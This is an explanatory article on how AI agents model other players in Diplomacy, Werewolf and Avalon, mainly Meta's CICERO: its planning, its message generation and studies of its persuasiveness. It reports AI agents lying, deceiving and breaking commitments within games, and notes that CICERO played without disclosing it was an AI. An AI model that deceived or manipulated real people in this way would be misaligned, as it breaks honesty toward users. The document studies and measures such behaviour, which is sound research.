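# Modeling other players' beliefs and intentions in negotiation and social-deduction games

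## What do Diplomacy, Werewolf and Avalon demand of a player?

In Diplomacy, Werewolf and Avalon, players talk, make deals or accusations, and then act on what they have come to believe about one another. Diplomacy is a board game of war and negotiation among seven European powers. Werewolf, also called Mafia, and Avalon are social-deduction games, in which every player gets a hidden role, meaning a secret identity or team that the others have to infer. AI researchers use all three games to study whether a machine can keep track of what other players know and want, win their trust, and mislead them.

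These games are of interest because they bear on whether language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, much of it about people: what they wanted, whom they suspected, why they lied. From this it might learn enough about other minds to act on, or it might learn only how people write about them. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes whether language models have any such ability as a matter of current debate.

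Games provide measurable results for that debate, because the experimenter knows every hidden role, a log records every message and move, and somebody wins. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, found that the evaluation of game-related AI is most standardized when a system simply plays a game with fixed bounds. Kelly (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, wrote that another reason for adding Werewolf to a public benchmark was that a model has to play both the truth-seeker and the deceiver, so one game measures how well it spots manipulation and how well it manipulates, without a real victim. The players in such tests are usually language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads the game so far and produces the player's messages and moves.

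A belief is what a player takes to be true, and an intention is what a player plans to do. If Ana thinks Ben is a werewolf, she holds a first-order belief. If she thinks Ben suspects her or Carla, she holds a second-order belief, which is a belief about what he believes. Much of the skill in these games involves reasoning about second-order beliefs.

### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. In *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the rulebook from current publisher Wizards of the Coast, 34 provinces on a map of Europe count as supply centers, and each center a country controls lets it keep one army or fleet. Six countries start with three centers and Russia starts with four, which leaves twelve unowned. The first player to control 18 wins, though the surviving players can agree to share a draw. Drawing lots for countries is the only element of chance.

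Each turn in Diplomacy opens with negotiation, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and fifteen minutes on later ones. Players may say anything to anyone, publicly or in private. They then all write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before writing their own.

Talking matters in Diplomacy because of the support rule. All units have equal strength and only one can occupy a province, so a unit attacking alone cannot push out a defender that stays put. But a neighboring unit can give up its own move to lend its strength to another unit. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, gives the example of an army in Brest that attacks Picardy with support from a fleet in the English Channel. The attack has a strength of two, so a single unsupported defender must retreat. The supporting fleet may belong to another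 player. A country with three units and several neighbors therefore needs help from players who are also trying to win 18 centers.

Talk in Diplomacy is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that players can send without giving anything up and that bind no one. In the rulebook's example of a blocked move, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to stay. Cheap talk can still carry information, because two players who both gain from a plan have reason to stick to it. Calhamer recommended deals that more or less enforce themselves. For example, Germany and Russia might agree to keep out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. None of these is a supply center, so a player who breaks the pact captures nothing on the first move, and the victim has time to respond. His general advice on negotiation was an application of theory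 of mind, in which a player imagines playing the other person's country and asks what offers and arguments would be welcome.

Predicting other players' moves also matters in the fighting. Calhamer describes a guessing game in which Italy owns Naples and Tunis but has only one fleet to defend them, and a single Turkish fleet can reach either. If both fleets head for the same place, they block each other and Italy loses nothing, but otherwise Turkey takes a center.

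A player's policy assigns a probability to each action the player might take in a given situation. Suppose Italy covers Naples half the time and Tunis the other half. Turkey then succeeds half the time, whichever port it attacks. But if Turkey attacks Naples four times in five and Italy has noticed, Italy can cover Naples every time and lose a center only one time in five. A Turkish player who realizes that Italy has noticed will attack Tunis. An agent can learn a policy from records of human games or through self-play, which is training against copies of itself. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) presents CICERO, an agent from Meta that plays the whole game, including the negotiations.

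### Lies, deception and broken commitments

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) distinguishes between lying, deceiving and breaking a promise, which people who write about these games often treat as the same thing. In its example, England has a fleet in Norway and offers to support a German fleet into Sweden. Germany agrees, but when the players reveal their orders, the German fleet is attacking Norway.

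Germany has broken a commitment because it stated a move and then did not make it. A program can check this without knowing what the player intended, by looking for the promised order among the final ones. Whether Germany also lied depends on what the player was thinking when they made the agreement. If they already planned to attack Norway, they lied, because they knew the statement was false. If they meant what they said, but then spotted a French threat and sent the fleet to Denmark without telling anyone, they broke the commitment without lying. A player can also write the wrong order by mistake, or falsely claim to have done so to cover a broken commitment.

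Deception is broader than lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive without ever saying anything untrue. Germany might talk at length, and truthfully, about Russian fleets near Sweden so that England stops thinking about Norway. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count it as deception when a player changes plans without telling an ally, because the ally is left acting on a false belief. This is broader than the ordinary sense of the word, which implies some intent to mislead, so "deception rates" may not be comparable between studies that define the term differently.

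Broken commitments, lies and deception are not equally easy to measure. Broken commitments can be counted from log files, so Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) could study them among purely artificial agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. To find lies, Wongkamjan and colleagues had to ask human players to label their own messages. Measuring deception in the full sense would require knowing what the listener believed before and after the message, which Wongkamjan and colleagues left to future work.

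### Werewolf

In Diplomacy everyone knows who plays which country but not what each will do next, while in Werewolf the players' roles are secret. Dimitry Davidoff invented Werewolf under the name Mafia in 1986, while studying psychology in Moscow. By his own account, he had asked a couple of students to agree secretly on a topic, then had the class guess it from their conversation. As he watched, he realized that the bigger secret was who had made the agreement.

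Andrew Plotkin, who gave the game its werewolf theme, set out a common version of the rules in *A Mind Game*. Two players are secretly werewolves, and each knows who the other is. The rest are villagers, one of whom is the seer. At night everybody closes their eyes, the werewolves silently choose someone to kill, and the seer points at one player and learns from the moderator whether that player is a werewolf. During the day the survivors argue and vote to kill a suspect, whose card is then revealed. The villagers win if they kill both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many werewolves as villagers. Living players may say anything but may not show their cards.

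The villagers have little evidence besides talk, votes and the list of the dead. Plotkin points out that accusing someone looks suspicious, and so does accusing no one. Agreeing with another player too often is also suspicious, and "therefore so is pretending not to agree".

The seer's role in Werewolf shows how social reading differs from social influence. Social reading is inferring other players' roles, beliefs or next decisions, while social influence is changing those decisions through messages. A seer who has found a werewolf doesn't need to infer that player's role, because the moderator has revealed it, but still has to convince the village, where any werewolf can also claim to be the seer. If the seer speaks up, the werewolves will probably kill them that night.

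*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) estimates how much information helps the villagers. Its version of the game has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, four ordinary villagers and a doctor, who can protect one person each night. In a simulation of 100,000 games without any communication, the villagers won 1.2% of the time. In a second simulation, where the seer announced every werewolf found and was always believed, the villagers won every game. Real play falls between these extremes because a seer cannot count on being believed.

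### Avalon

Avalon also hides a team of evil players among the good, but nobody is eliminated and the players' actions provide stronger evidence. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) describes a six-player version with four good players and two evil ones. A leader proposes a team to go on a quest, and all the players discuss the proposal and vote on it. If it doesn't win a majority, the team is rejected and the leadership passes to another player. If it does, each team member secretly plays a card. Good players must support the quest, while evil players may sabotage it or support it to look innocent. One sabotage card is usually enough to make the quest fail. The good team wins after three successful quests, and the evil team wins after three failed ones. The evil team also wins if five proposed teams in a row are rejected, according to Dized's *The Resistance*, a question-and-answer guide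 to the rules, so good players cannot keep rejecting teams indefinitely.

A failed quest proves that at least one member of the team is evil, without showing which. Sometimes that is enough to work out a player's role with certainty, as in a puzzle from Rahimirad and colleagues with five players, two of them evil. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. Each pair must contain an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve, the fifth player, is certainly good. The other four each have a 50% chance of being evil. Solving the puzzle requires no psychology, yet some of the reasoning models the researchers tried, including smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, failed to conclude that Eve is good.

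In Avalon, Merlin is a good player who knows who the evil players are (all but one of them, in some variants) and wants to steer the others away from teams that include them. But if good is about to win, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to help without looking well informed, which means tracking what the evil players believe about who knows what. Another good player, Percival, is shown Merlin and the evil Morgana but not told which is which.

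Rahimirad and colleagues removed Merlin and the other special characters from Avalon to focus on detecting deception. In their version, players must still find a hidden team, but no one has to conceal knowledge from an Assassin.

### What guessing alone would score

An agent that finds the hidden players in half its games might be impressive or worthless, depending on the chance baseline, which is the score that random guessing would get under the same rules.

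In a ten-player game of Mafia with two mafia members, a guesser who names two suspects at random chooses among 45 possible pairs. The eight innocent players form 28 of these pairs, so the guess includes at least one mafia member with probability 1 − 28/45, or 37.8%. Only one pair contains both mafia members, so the chance of naming both is 2.2%. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) reports nearly the same figures, 37.77% and 2.20%, from a simulation of a million guesses.

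The same sum gives quite different answers for groups of other sizes, still with two mafia:

| Players | Chance of naming at least one | Chance of naming both |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.4% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 1.5% |

Kao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, read transcripts of ten-player games between AI agents and name two suspects. Averaged over transcripts of different lengths, it named at least one mafia member 52.3% of the time, clearly better than chance. The same score in a seven-player game would be no better than chance. Given only the first day's discussion, the model named at least one mafia member in 11 of 35 games, compared with about 13 expected from random guessing.

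The baseline also depends on what the guesser already knows. An innocent player can rule herself out and choose among the other nine, which raises the chance of naming at least one mafia member to 41.7%. The mafia can kill only bystanders, so by the third day, after two players have died at night, anyone who understands that rule can choose among the remaining eight, for a baseline of 46.4%. Kao and colleagues compared every day's results with the same 37.77%. Their detector's third-day score of 68.75% beats both higher baselines, but the margin due to reading the conversation is smaller than the comparison with 37.77% suggests.

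Win rates also need careful interpretation. Bailis and colleagues found that villagers who do not communicate win 1.2% of games. Their rule that exile requires a majority probably explains much of this result, because scattered votes seldom produce one. If the village instead exiled one player at random every day, and the doctor never saved anyone, it would win 8 games in 35, or about 23%, without discussion.

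## How did CICERO predict and influence other Diplomacy players?

CICERO combines a language model that writes its messages with a planning engine that predicts the other players' moves and chooses CICERO's own. Meta's researchers trained these components on records of human games and through self-play. An agent trained by only one of these methods would have been a poor ally, and the reasons for this explain much of CICERO's design.

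### Why self-play alone fails with human partners

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average, however that opponent learned to play. This guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation, because there may be many good ways to cooperate and a player has to use the one that everyone else is using.

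Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several possible equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Self-driving cars trained in a simulator might learn to avoid every crash there, then drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they enter. In a simple traffic game, separate training runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents from one run scored worse among agents from another. Adding a few examples of an existing group's behavior to the training made agents far more likely to learn that group's side.

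Diplomacy players rely on conventions even when they can't talk. A support order works only if it names the exact move the other player makes, so two allies who agree on a victim can still fail by picking different units or regions. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play in no-press Diplomacy, which has no messages. DORA beat top human players in a two-player variant, averaging 78% of the points after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%, a single DORA scored 11% among six copies of an agent built on human data. A single copy of that agent scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. A second DORA, trained from a different random start, also did poorly with the first, as one copy of either version scored between 3% and 8% among six of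 the other.

DORA also did badly with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which 62 people played 200 games, with one agent in each game. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. A version of Diplodocus, an agent that also learned by self-play but was penalized for straying from human habits, ranked first with an average of 27%.

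The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes how self-play agents that score well together fail with partners who trained separately. Language is the extreme case, because an agent that learned to talk from scratch with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Learning English from human text may not be enough for a model to coordinate well with people either. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players took turns describing abstract figures so that the partner could pick the right one from a grid. They went through the figures five times. Human pairs succeeded 93% of the time by the last round, while pairs of GPT-5 models reached 99% by the fourth. Mixed pairs reached only about 70%, partly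 because people said things like "the ice skater" while GPT-5 listed shapes and angles. Instructions to write short, humanlike descriptions helped the mixed pairs, but these pairs still did worse than the human ones.

### Why copying people is not enough

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what human players did in recorded games. The resulting players tend to be weaker than the people they copy, and in games with dialogue they are also gullible.

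*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an imitation model chooses moves for England. The model first assigned a 94% probability to sending an army by sea to Norway, a natural continuation of England's opening. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model now assigned Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned that thanks predict the move but could not infer that the agreement caused both.

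CICERO also did better against imitation agents when it sent more messages. In simulated games against six of them, its average score rose from 32.0% to 50.4% when the researchers switched on settings that made it send about four times as many messages. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the human data, in which players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. Against six copies of CICERO, the extra messages made almost no difference (it scored 15.7%, while equal players would average 14.3%). CICERO also used an imitation model to interpret conversations, but it checked that model's predictions against what each player stood to gain.

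### Turning plans into messages

Meta's researchers trained CICERO's language model first on internet text and then on Diplomacy games. The model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes a dataset of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in all. The model learned to predict each message from the sender's conversations so far, the state of the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating. During play, the researchers always set the rating to the highest of five bands so that the model would imitate strong players.

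A model with this training writes what a good player might write, whether or not it fits CICERO's plans. The researchers therefore gave the model one more input, which they called an intent. An intent is the set of moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make in the current turn and the next few if neither said anything more after the message.

Human players had not recorded their intents, so the researchers inferred them for millions of old messages using a second model, trained to predict orders from conversations. The orders that players went on to give were an unreliable guide, because a player might have lied or changed plans later in the turn. To filter out turns that looked dishonest from the second model's training data, the researchers estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next, and dropped the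 5% with the highest estimates.

This intent model then labeled every message. Its input was the conversation only up to that message, followed by two invented lines in which each player confirmed having entered the orders. It therefore predicted the moves the players would make if both meant what they had just said. A lie was labeled with the moves it promised rather than the moves the liar was planning.

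The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had marked by hand. A basic version of the intent model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and leaving out suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

During a game, the planning engine supplies the intent for each message, which consists of a move for CICERO and a move for the recipient. CICERO's move is the one it currently plans to make. To choose the recipient's move, CICERO first lists moves that the player might realistically agree to. Each must be at least a tenth as likely as that player's most likely move, according to both the planner's prediction and a model of what people tend to discuss in such a position. CICERO then picks the move on the list that would help it most, and the language model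 writes a message to match the intent.

CICERO influences other players mainly by asking for the most useful thing they might plausibly do. When its planner predicts the recipient's moves, it also favors those that would benefit the recipient, so CICERO can suggest something better than the recipient would have thought of alone. In one position where CICERO played England, it was given an intent to land an army in Belgium with French help, and it asked France for support. When the intent was to send the army to Norway and help France take Belgium, it offered France support instead.

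CICERO recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan. It could therefore break a commitment that had matched its plan when it wrote the message, which matters for the later dispute over its honesty.

Because the language model worked from intents, it also did not need to determine which moves were legal or wise. CICERO's model was small by later standards. Three years later, *Human-level play* had successors that relied on general-purpose models, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software for testing any large language model on the full game, including negotiation.

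### Weighing words against interests

CICERO's planner uses piKL, an algorithm that *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced for games without dialogue. piKL assumes that every player wants a good result but also tends to act as people usually do in that situation. An anchor policy, learned from human games, predicts this usual behavior. CICERO's anchor policy depends on the conversation as well as the board, so a message can change CICERO's prediction of what a player will do.

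Let π be a player's policy, τ the anchor policy and u(π) the expected value of π given what the others are likely to do. Value here means a share of the final score, between 0 and 1. piKL assumes that the player seeks the policy with the highest

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one policy departs from another. It is zero when the two match, and it grows as π puts more weight on moves that τ considers unlikely. The number λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from the anchor. If the values of the moves are fixed, the best policy under this rule gives each move a probability proportional to

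τ(move) × exp(value of move / λ)

In a real game, the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the value of each player's moves, given the current predictions for the others, applies the formula, and averages the result with those of earlier rounds. The averages approach an equilibrium in which all players do as well as they can, given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from their anchors.

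If the anchor treats all moves as equally likely, the result is what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make large mistakes less often than small ones. Basing the anchor on human data improves on this by accounting for which moves people favor. Jacob and colleagues found that, with λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders in no-press Diplomacy about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents.

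Suppose that CICERO is France, and that England, which has been attacking it, sends a friendly message promising to pull back. Going by the conversation, the anchor policy gives "withdraw" a probability of 0.8 and "attack" 0.2. But the position on the board favors an attack, which is worth 0.20 to England, while withdrawing is worth 0.10. (These numbers are invented, and the values stay fixed so that a single update is easy to follow.)

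At λ = 0.1, "withdraw" gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(1), or 2.17, and "attack" gets 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.48. The probability of an attack is 1.48 / (2.17 + 1.48), or about 40%. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ, and for a hostile message that reverses the anchor to 0.8 for "attack" and 0.2 for "withdraw".

| λ | Chance of attack after friendly message | Chance of attack after hostile message |
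|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 99.8% |

At λ = 1, CICERO would base its prediction almost entirely on what England wrote. At λ = 0.02, it would expect an attack regardless of England's tone. After the friendly message, it would consider the two moves equally likely when λ is about 0.07.

This follows from the objective. Attacking every time, instead of following the anchor, would raise England's expected value by 0.08, from 0.12 to 0.20, but that policy has a divergence of 1.61 from the anchor. The penalty for this divergence is 0.16 when λ is 0.1, twice what England would gain, but only 0.03 when λ is 0.02.

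piKL can discount a promise based on how much the speaker would gain by breaking it, without judging whether the speaker is lying. If withdrawing and attacking were worth the same to England, the chance of an attack would stay at 20% for every λ, and CICERO would not discount the message. Calhamer's advice to make deals that enforce themselves rests on the same reasoning. At a low λ, however, CICERO would wrongly expect an attack from an English player who keeps promises even when breaking them would help England.

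CICERO hedged against this by using six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, and drawing one at random for each player in each round. This refinement came from the work on Diplodocus, where Bakhtin and colleagues suggested treating each λ as a type of player, ranging from those who stick closely to human habits to those who follow their own advantage. In the example, the chance of attack averages about 76% across the six values. CICERO also raised λ in positions where the outcome was especially uncertain, because the researchers' informal impression was that people are less sensitive to small differences in value in those positions.

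*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* includes a similar case in which CICERO, playing France, proposed a truce to England and responded differently to three possible replies. When England agreed and asked France to move its fleet back, CICERO estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat, and pulled back its fleet. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, CICERO estimated about a 90% chance that England would attack, and attacked first. When England accepted on condition that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulled back the fleet but kept the armies there, because moving them would have left France too exposed.

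### Keeping track of who has heard what

Negotiations in CICERO's games were private, so each player knew only part of what was said. If CICERO, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France can't respond to that plan. A planner that used every conversation to predict each player's policy would predict that France would react to a message it had never seen.

CICERO modeled each of the other six players separately. It formed an anchor policy from its conversation with that player, then ran piKL for the two of them for 256 rounds. Moves for the remaining five players came from a model that took no dialogue as input. This method accounted for second-order beliefs in a limited way. CICERO did not explicitly represent what France believed about Italy, for example, but the only dialogue it used to predict France's moves was dialogue that France had also seen.

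CICERO couldn't see other players' talks with each other, but those talks still affected their moves. For example, Germany might have promised to support a French army into one of two provinces, Ruhr or Munich. If CICERO gave each province an even chance and predicted the two countries' moves separately, half of its predictions would have Germany supporting a move that France wasn't making. To avoid this, CICERO drew 1,000 combinations of moves from its separate predictions, then gave more weight to those that made sense together, according to a model that had learned how players coordinate.

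CICERO then looked for the move that would do best against these combined predictions. It chose the move *a* with the highest

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

where τ is again the anchor, this time for CICERO's own moves in light of what it had said. The multiplier is so small that CICERO's words worked mostly as a tiebreaker. A move that looked ten times less likely, given the conversation, had to be worth only about 0.007 more, or 0.7% of the total score. In the earlier example, CICERO in England's place would have attacked.

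All of this depends on good estimates of what a position is worth. The human records contained only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is weak evidence of the value of any one position earlier in the game. The researchers therefore generated more data through self-play. Simulating conversations in all those games would have taken too much computation, so the training games had no dialogue. Instead, a version of piKL kept play close to a model of how all seven players move together in human games, where their moves already reflect the deals they made. When the researchers replaced the resulting estimates with ones learned from human games alone, CICERO's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

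### Filtering the messages

The language model often produced messages that made no sense, contradicted earlier ones or gave away too much information. In one test game, CICERO, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move to Venice and later said that it was "not a fan" of the idea. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that CICERO had suggested it. A mistake like this can lose a player an ally, and CICERO had many chances to make one because it sent an average of 128 messages per game.

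CICERO first screened its draft messages with 16 classifiers, models that sort messages into acceptable and unacceptable. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from spoiled ones. They made the spoiled ones by, for example, changing "Move to Paris" to "Move to Picardy" or having a weaker model fill in missing words. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. In live games, they rejected 53% of the language model's messages, including many that were probably harmless.

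Another filter checked that a message fit CICERO's plan. It compared how likely the planned move looked before and after the message, and blocked the message if the move became noticeably less likely. On a set of 1,013 messages, the filter blocked 65% of those that contradicted the plan and 24% of the rest. Only 20 messages contradicted the plan, so the 65% figure is a rough estimate.

The third check concerned strategy. CICERO normally wrote messages that matched its real plans, which made it easy to work with but could also warn a player it was about to attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing that you will play rock in rock-paper-scissors. When the wording seemed likely to matter, CICERO wrote eight possible messages. For each one, it used piKL to predict what the recipient would do after reading it and how well CICERO's planned move would then turn out. It discarded the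 three worst and chose at random from the rest. When Diplomacy experts compared accepted messages with rejected ones and had a preference, they preferred the accepted message 62% of the time.

CICERO came closest to reasoning about the effect of its own words in this last filter. A message could improve the forecast only by changing the recipient's anchor policy, which helped keep CICERO from overestimating its influence. Asking for something against the recipient's interests would do little good, since piKL would predict a refusal.

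A separate model decided when CICERO should message each player. Because it had learned from average players, it would have sent too few messages on its own. The top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers added rules that made CICERO start more conversations, especially when its plan involved helping another player or attacking a common enemy.

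### How good were the messages?

The researchers compared three versions of the language model in 126 game situations to test whether information about the board and the intents improved the dialogue. One version received only the earlier dialogue, another also received the state of the game, and the full CICERO model received the intents as well. Two expert players rated each unfiltered message on whether it fitted the state of the game, fitted CICERO's plan for its next moves, and was notably good by the standards of an average human player.

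| What the model saw | Fits the game state | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Dialogue and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Dialogue, game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Giving the model the game state did the most to reduce messages about impossible situations. The intents had their largest effect on whether messages fitted the plan, which was their purpose. They also raised the number of high-quality messages from 37 to 47, though with only 126 situations that gain could be partly due to chance. The full model was also the best of the three at predicting what human players had written.

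The ratings have some weaknesses as evidence. Both experts co-wrote the study andchose situations they found interesting. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version. They did not rate human messages in the same way, so the results show that intents helped, but not how close CICERO came to a good human negotiator. Even the full model fell short of the high-quality mark in more than three fifths of cases.

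### What CICERO did not model

CICERO calculated a probability for each set of orders that a player might give. It represented players' intentions only as likely moves, and their beliefs only through the record of which messages each player had seen. The abstract of *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes CICERO more broadly, as "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations".

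During a game, CICERO never explicitly estimated whether a given message was false, although the researchers had used a measure of dishonesty to clean up its training data. If England promised to withdraw and CICERO predicted an attack, the prediction did not distinguish between a lie, a mistake and a likely change of mind. Human players often care about the difference because it affects how they treat an ally in later turns.

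CICERO's strategic reasoning also used dialogue only as a guide to the current turn's moves. Old conversations could still affect its predictions because the anchor policy took the dialogue history as input, so an angry exchange might make an attack look more likely. But CICERO did not work out how a message sent now would change a relationship several turns later. It estimated a position's value from the board and recent orders, without considering anything the players had said. It could not decide to give up a supply center one year to earn a neighbor's trust for the next.

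Intents limited what CICERO could deliberately do with language. They could represent "you support me into Bulgaria" but not a decision to ask a question, explain a past move or reveal a useful secret. CICERO sometimes did these things without its planner choosing them, because it imitated human players who did them. The researchers considered richer intents, including ones that set a message's tone or covered a third player's moves. They decided against them because richer intents would have been harder to label in old games, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to push the language model into situations unlike its training data.

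## Did CICERO win through talk or through tactics?

CICERO scored about twice as much as the people it played against in a game built around negotiation. Later evidence suggests that most of this lead came from choosing better moves, and that CICERO was less persuasive than the human players.

### The league result

Meta's researchers entered CICERO in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games of "blitz" Diplomacy, in which players have five minutes to negotiate each turn and a game takes less than two hours. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, with 21 participants.

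The gap between 25.8% and 12.4% is partly arithmetic, because the seven players share a fixed total, and if one takes 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%. CICERO scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that equal players would average. The scoring system also favored the leader. Games stopped at the end of 1908, and unless someone had already won outright, each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their supply center count. If the players finished with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the leader would hold 29% of the centers and get 42% of the points.

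CICERO's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. The website's users were told that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not announce CICERO's presence in any game because they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had recognized CICERO as an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. The researchers thought the short turns helped hide its mistakes.

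The league results show that CICERO was a strong player, but not why. Its messages may have won it allies, or its planner may have outmaneuvered people who would have treated it much the same if it had said nothing. Diplodocus, an earlier agent with a similar planner, averaged 27% against people in games where nobody could send messages. Good planning could therefore produce a lead of this size without any talk, although the two agents' averages come from different players and formats and don't show that talk was useless to CICERO.

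### Silencing some of the copies

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by running 180 games in which all seven players were copies of CICERO. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In 60 games, the talking copies wrote ordinary English. In another 60, only the content about moves and other game actions got through. In the remaining 60, the recipient instead got a random message from an old human game, matched to the two countries and the year. These messages looked like Diplomacy talk but seldom fitted the position on the board.

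The researchers then estimated how many supply centers each kind of communication added compared with random messages. No kind, including ordinary English, did better than messages stripped down to game actions, which added 0.2 centers (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling country in these games, added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6), an estimate 14 times as large.

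This is good evidence that copies of CICERO gain little from talking to one another, but weaker evidence about games with people. CICERO discounts a promise if the speaker would gain by breaking it, so other players' words have limited influence on it. In Meta's simulations, extra messages had helped CICERO against gullible imitation agents but barely against its own copies. The confidence interval also includes gains of up to 0.9 centers, which would matter in a game where the average player holds fewer than five.

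A more direct test would be to restrict CICERO's messages in games against people and check whether it still won as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed such an experiment as future work.

### Persuading people

The same researchers also ran 24 games between CICERO and people recruited from Diplomacy forums, who earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games.

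CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats, so that record should be compared with the about 14 games it would have won if every seat had been equally likely to win. It is fairer to compare CICERO's final supply center counts with those of people who played the same country. CICERO averaged more centers than people did in all seven countries. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centers to 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9). Some of these averages come from very few games, as people played England only five times.

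To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what players would have done without the conversation. They asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation. For CICERO, they recorded the plan that its messages were based on. They then compared these plans with the final orders. If Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany then orders the fleet to Sweden, that counts as successful persuasion by England.

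To find the suggestions among more than 27,000 messages, the researchers trained a program to translate players' English into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. They then searched the translations for moves. In a sample they checked, 81% of the cases of persuasion the program found were real, and it found 72% of the real cases.

People and CICERO tried to persuade others at about the same rate, in around 8% of their messages, but people succeeded more often:

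| Who was persuading whom | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A person persuading a person | 21.1% |
| CICERO persuading a person | 10.9% |
| A person persuading CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO persuading CICERO | 7.0% |

CICERO was thus about half as persuasive as people when the listener was human, and it was also harder to persuade.

The comparison may understate how persuasive CICERO had been in the league, because players in these games knew that bots were present, and some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a bot. Players also became good at spotting the bots. By the end of a game, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 would mean finding every bot without accusing any person.

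The definition of persuasion may also have understated CICERO's influence. A suggestion didn't count if the recipient was already planning the move, and CICERO chose its requests from moves the recipient seemed reasonably likely to make. The program looked back only one message, so it missed plans that two players worked out over a long exchange. It also could not measure the effect of talk that wasn't about specific moves. When the researchers annotated 8,878 passages from human games to train their program, about half contained no plan for a move, but friendly conversation of that kind may still have decided who attacked whom.

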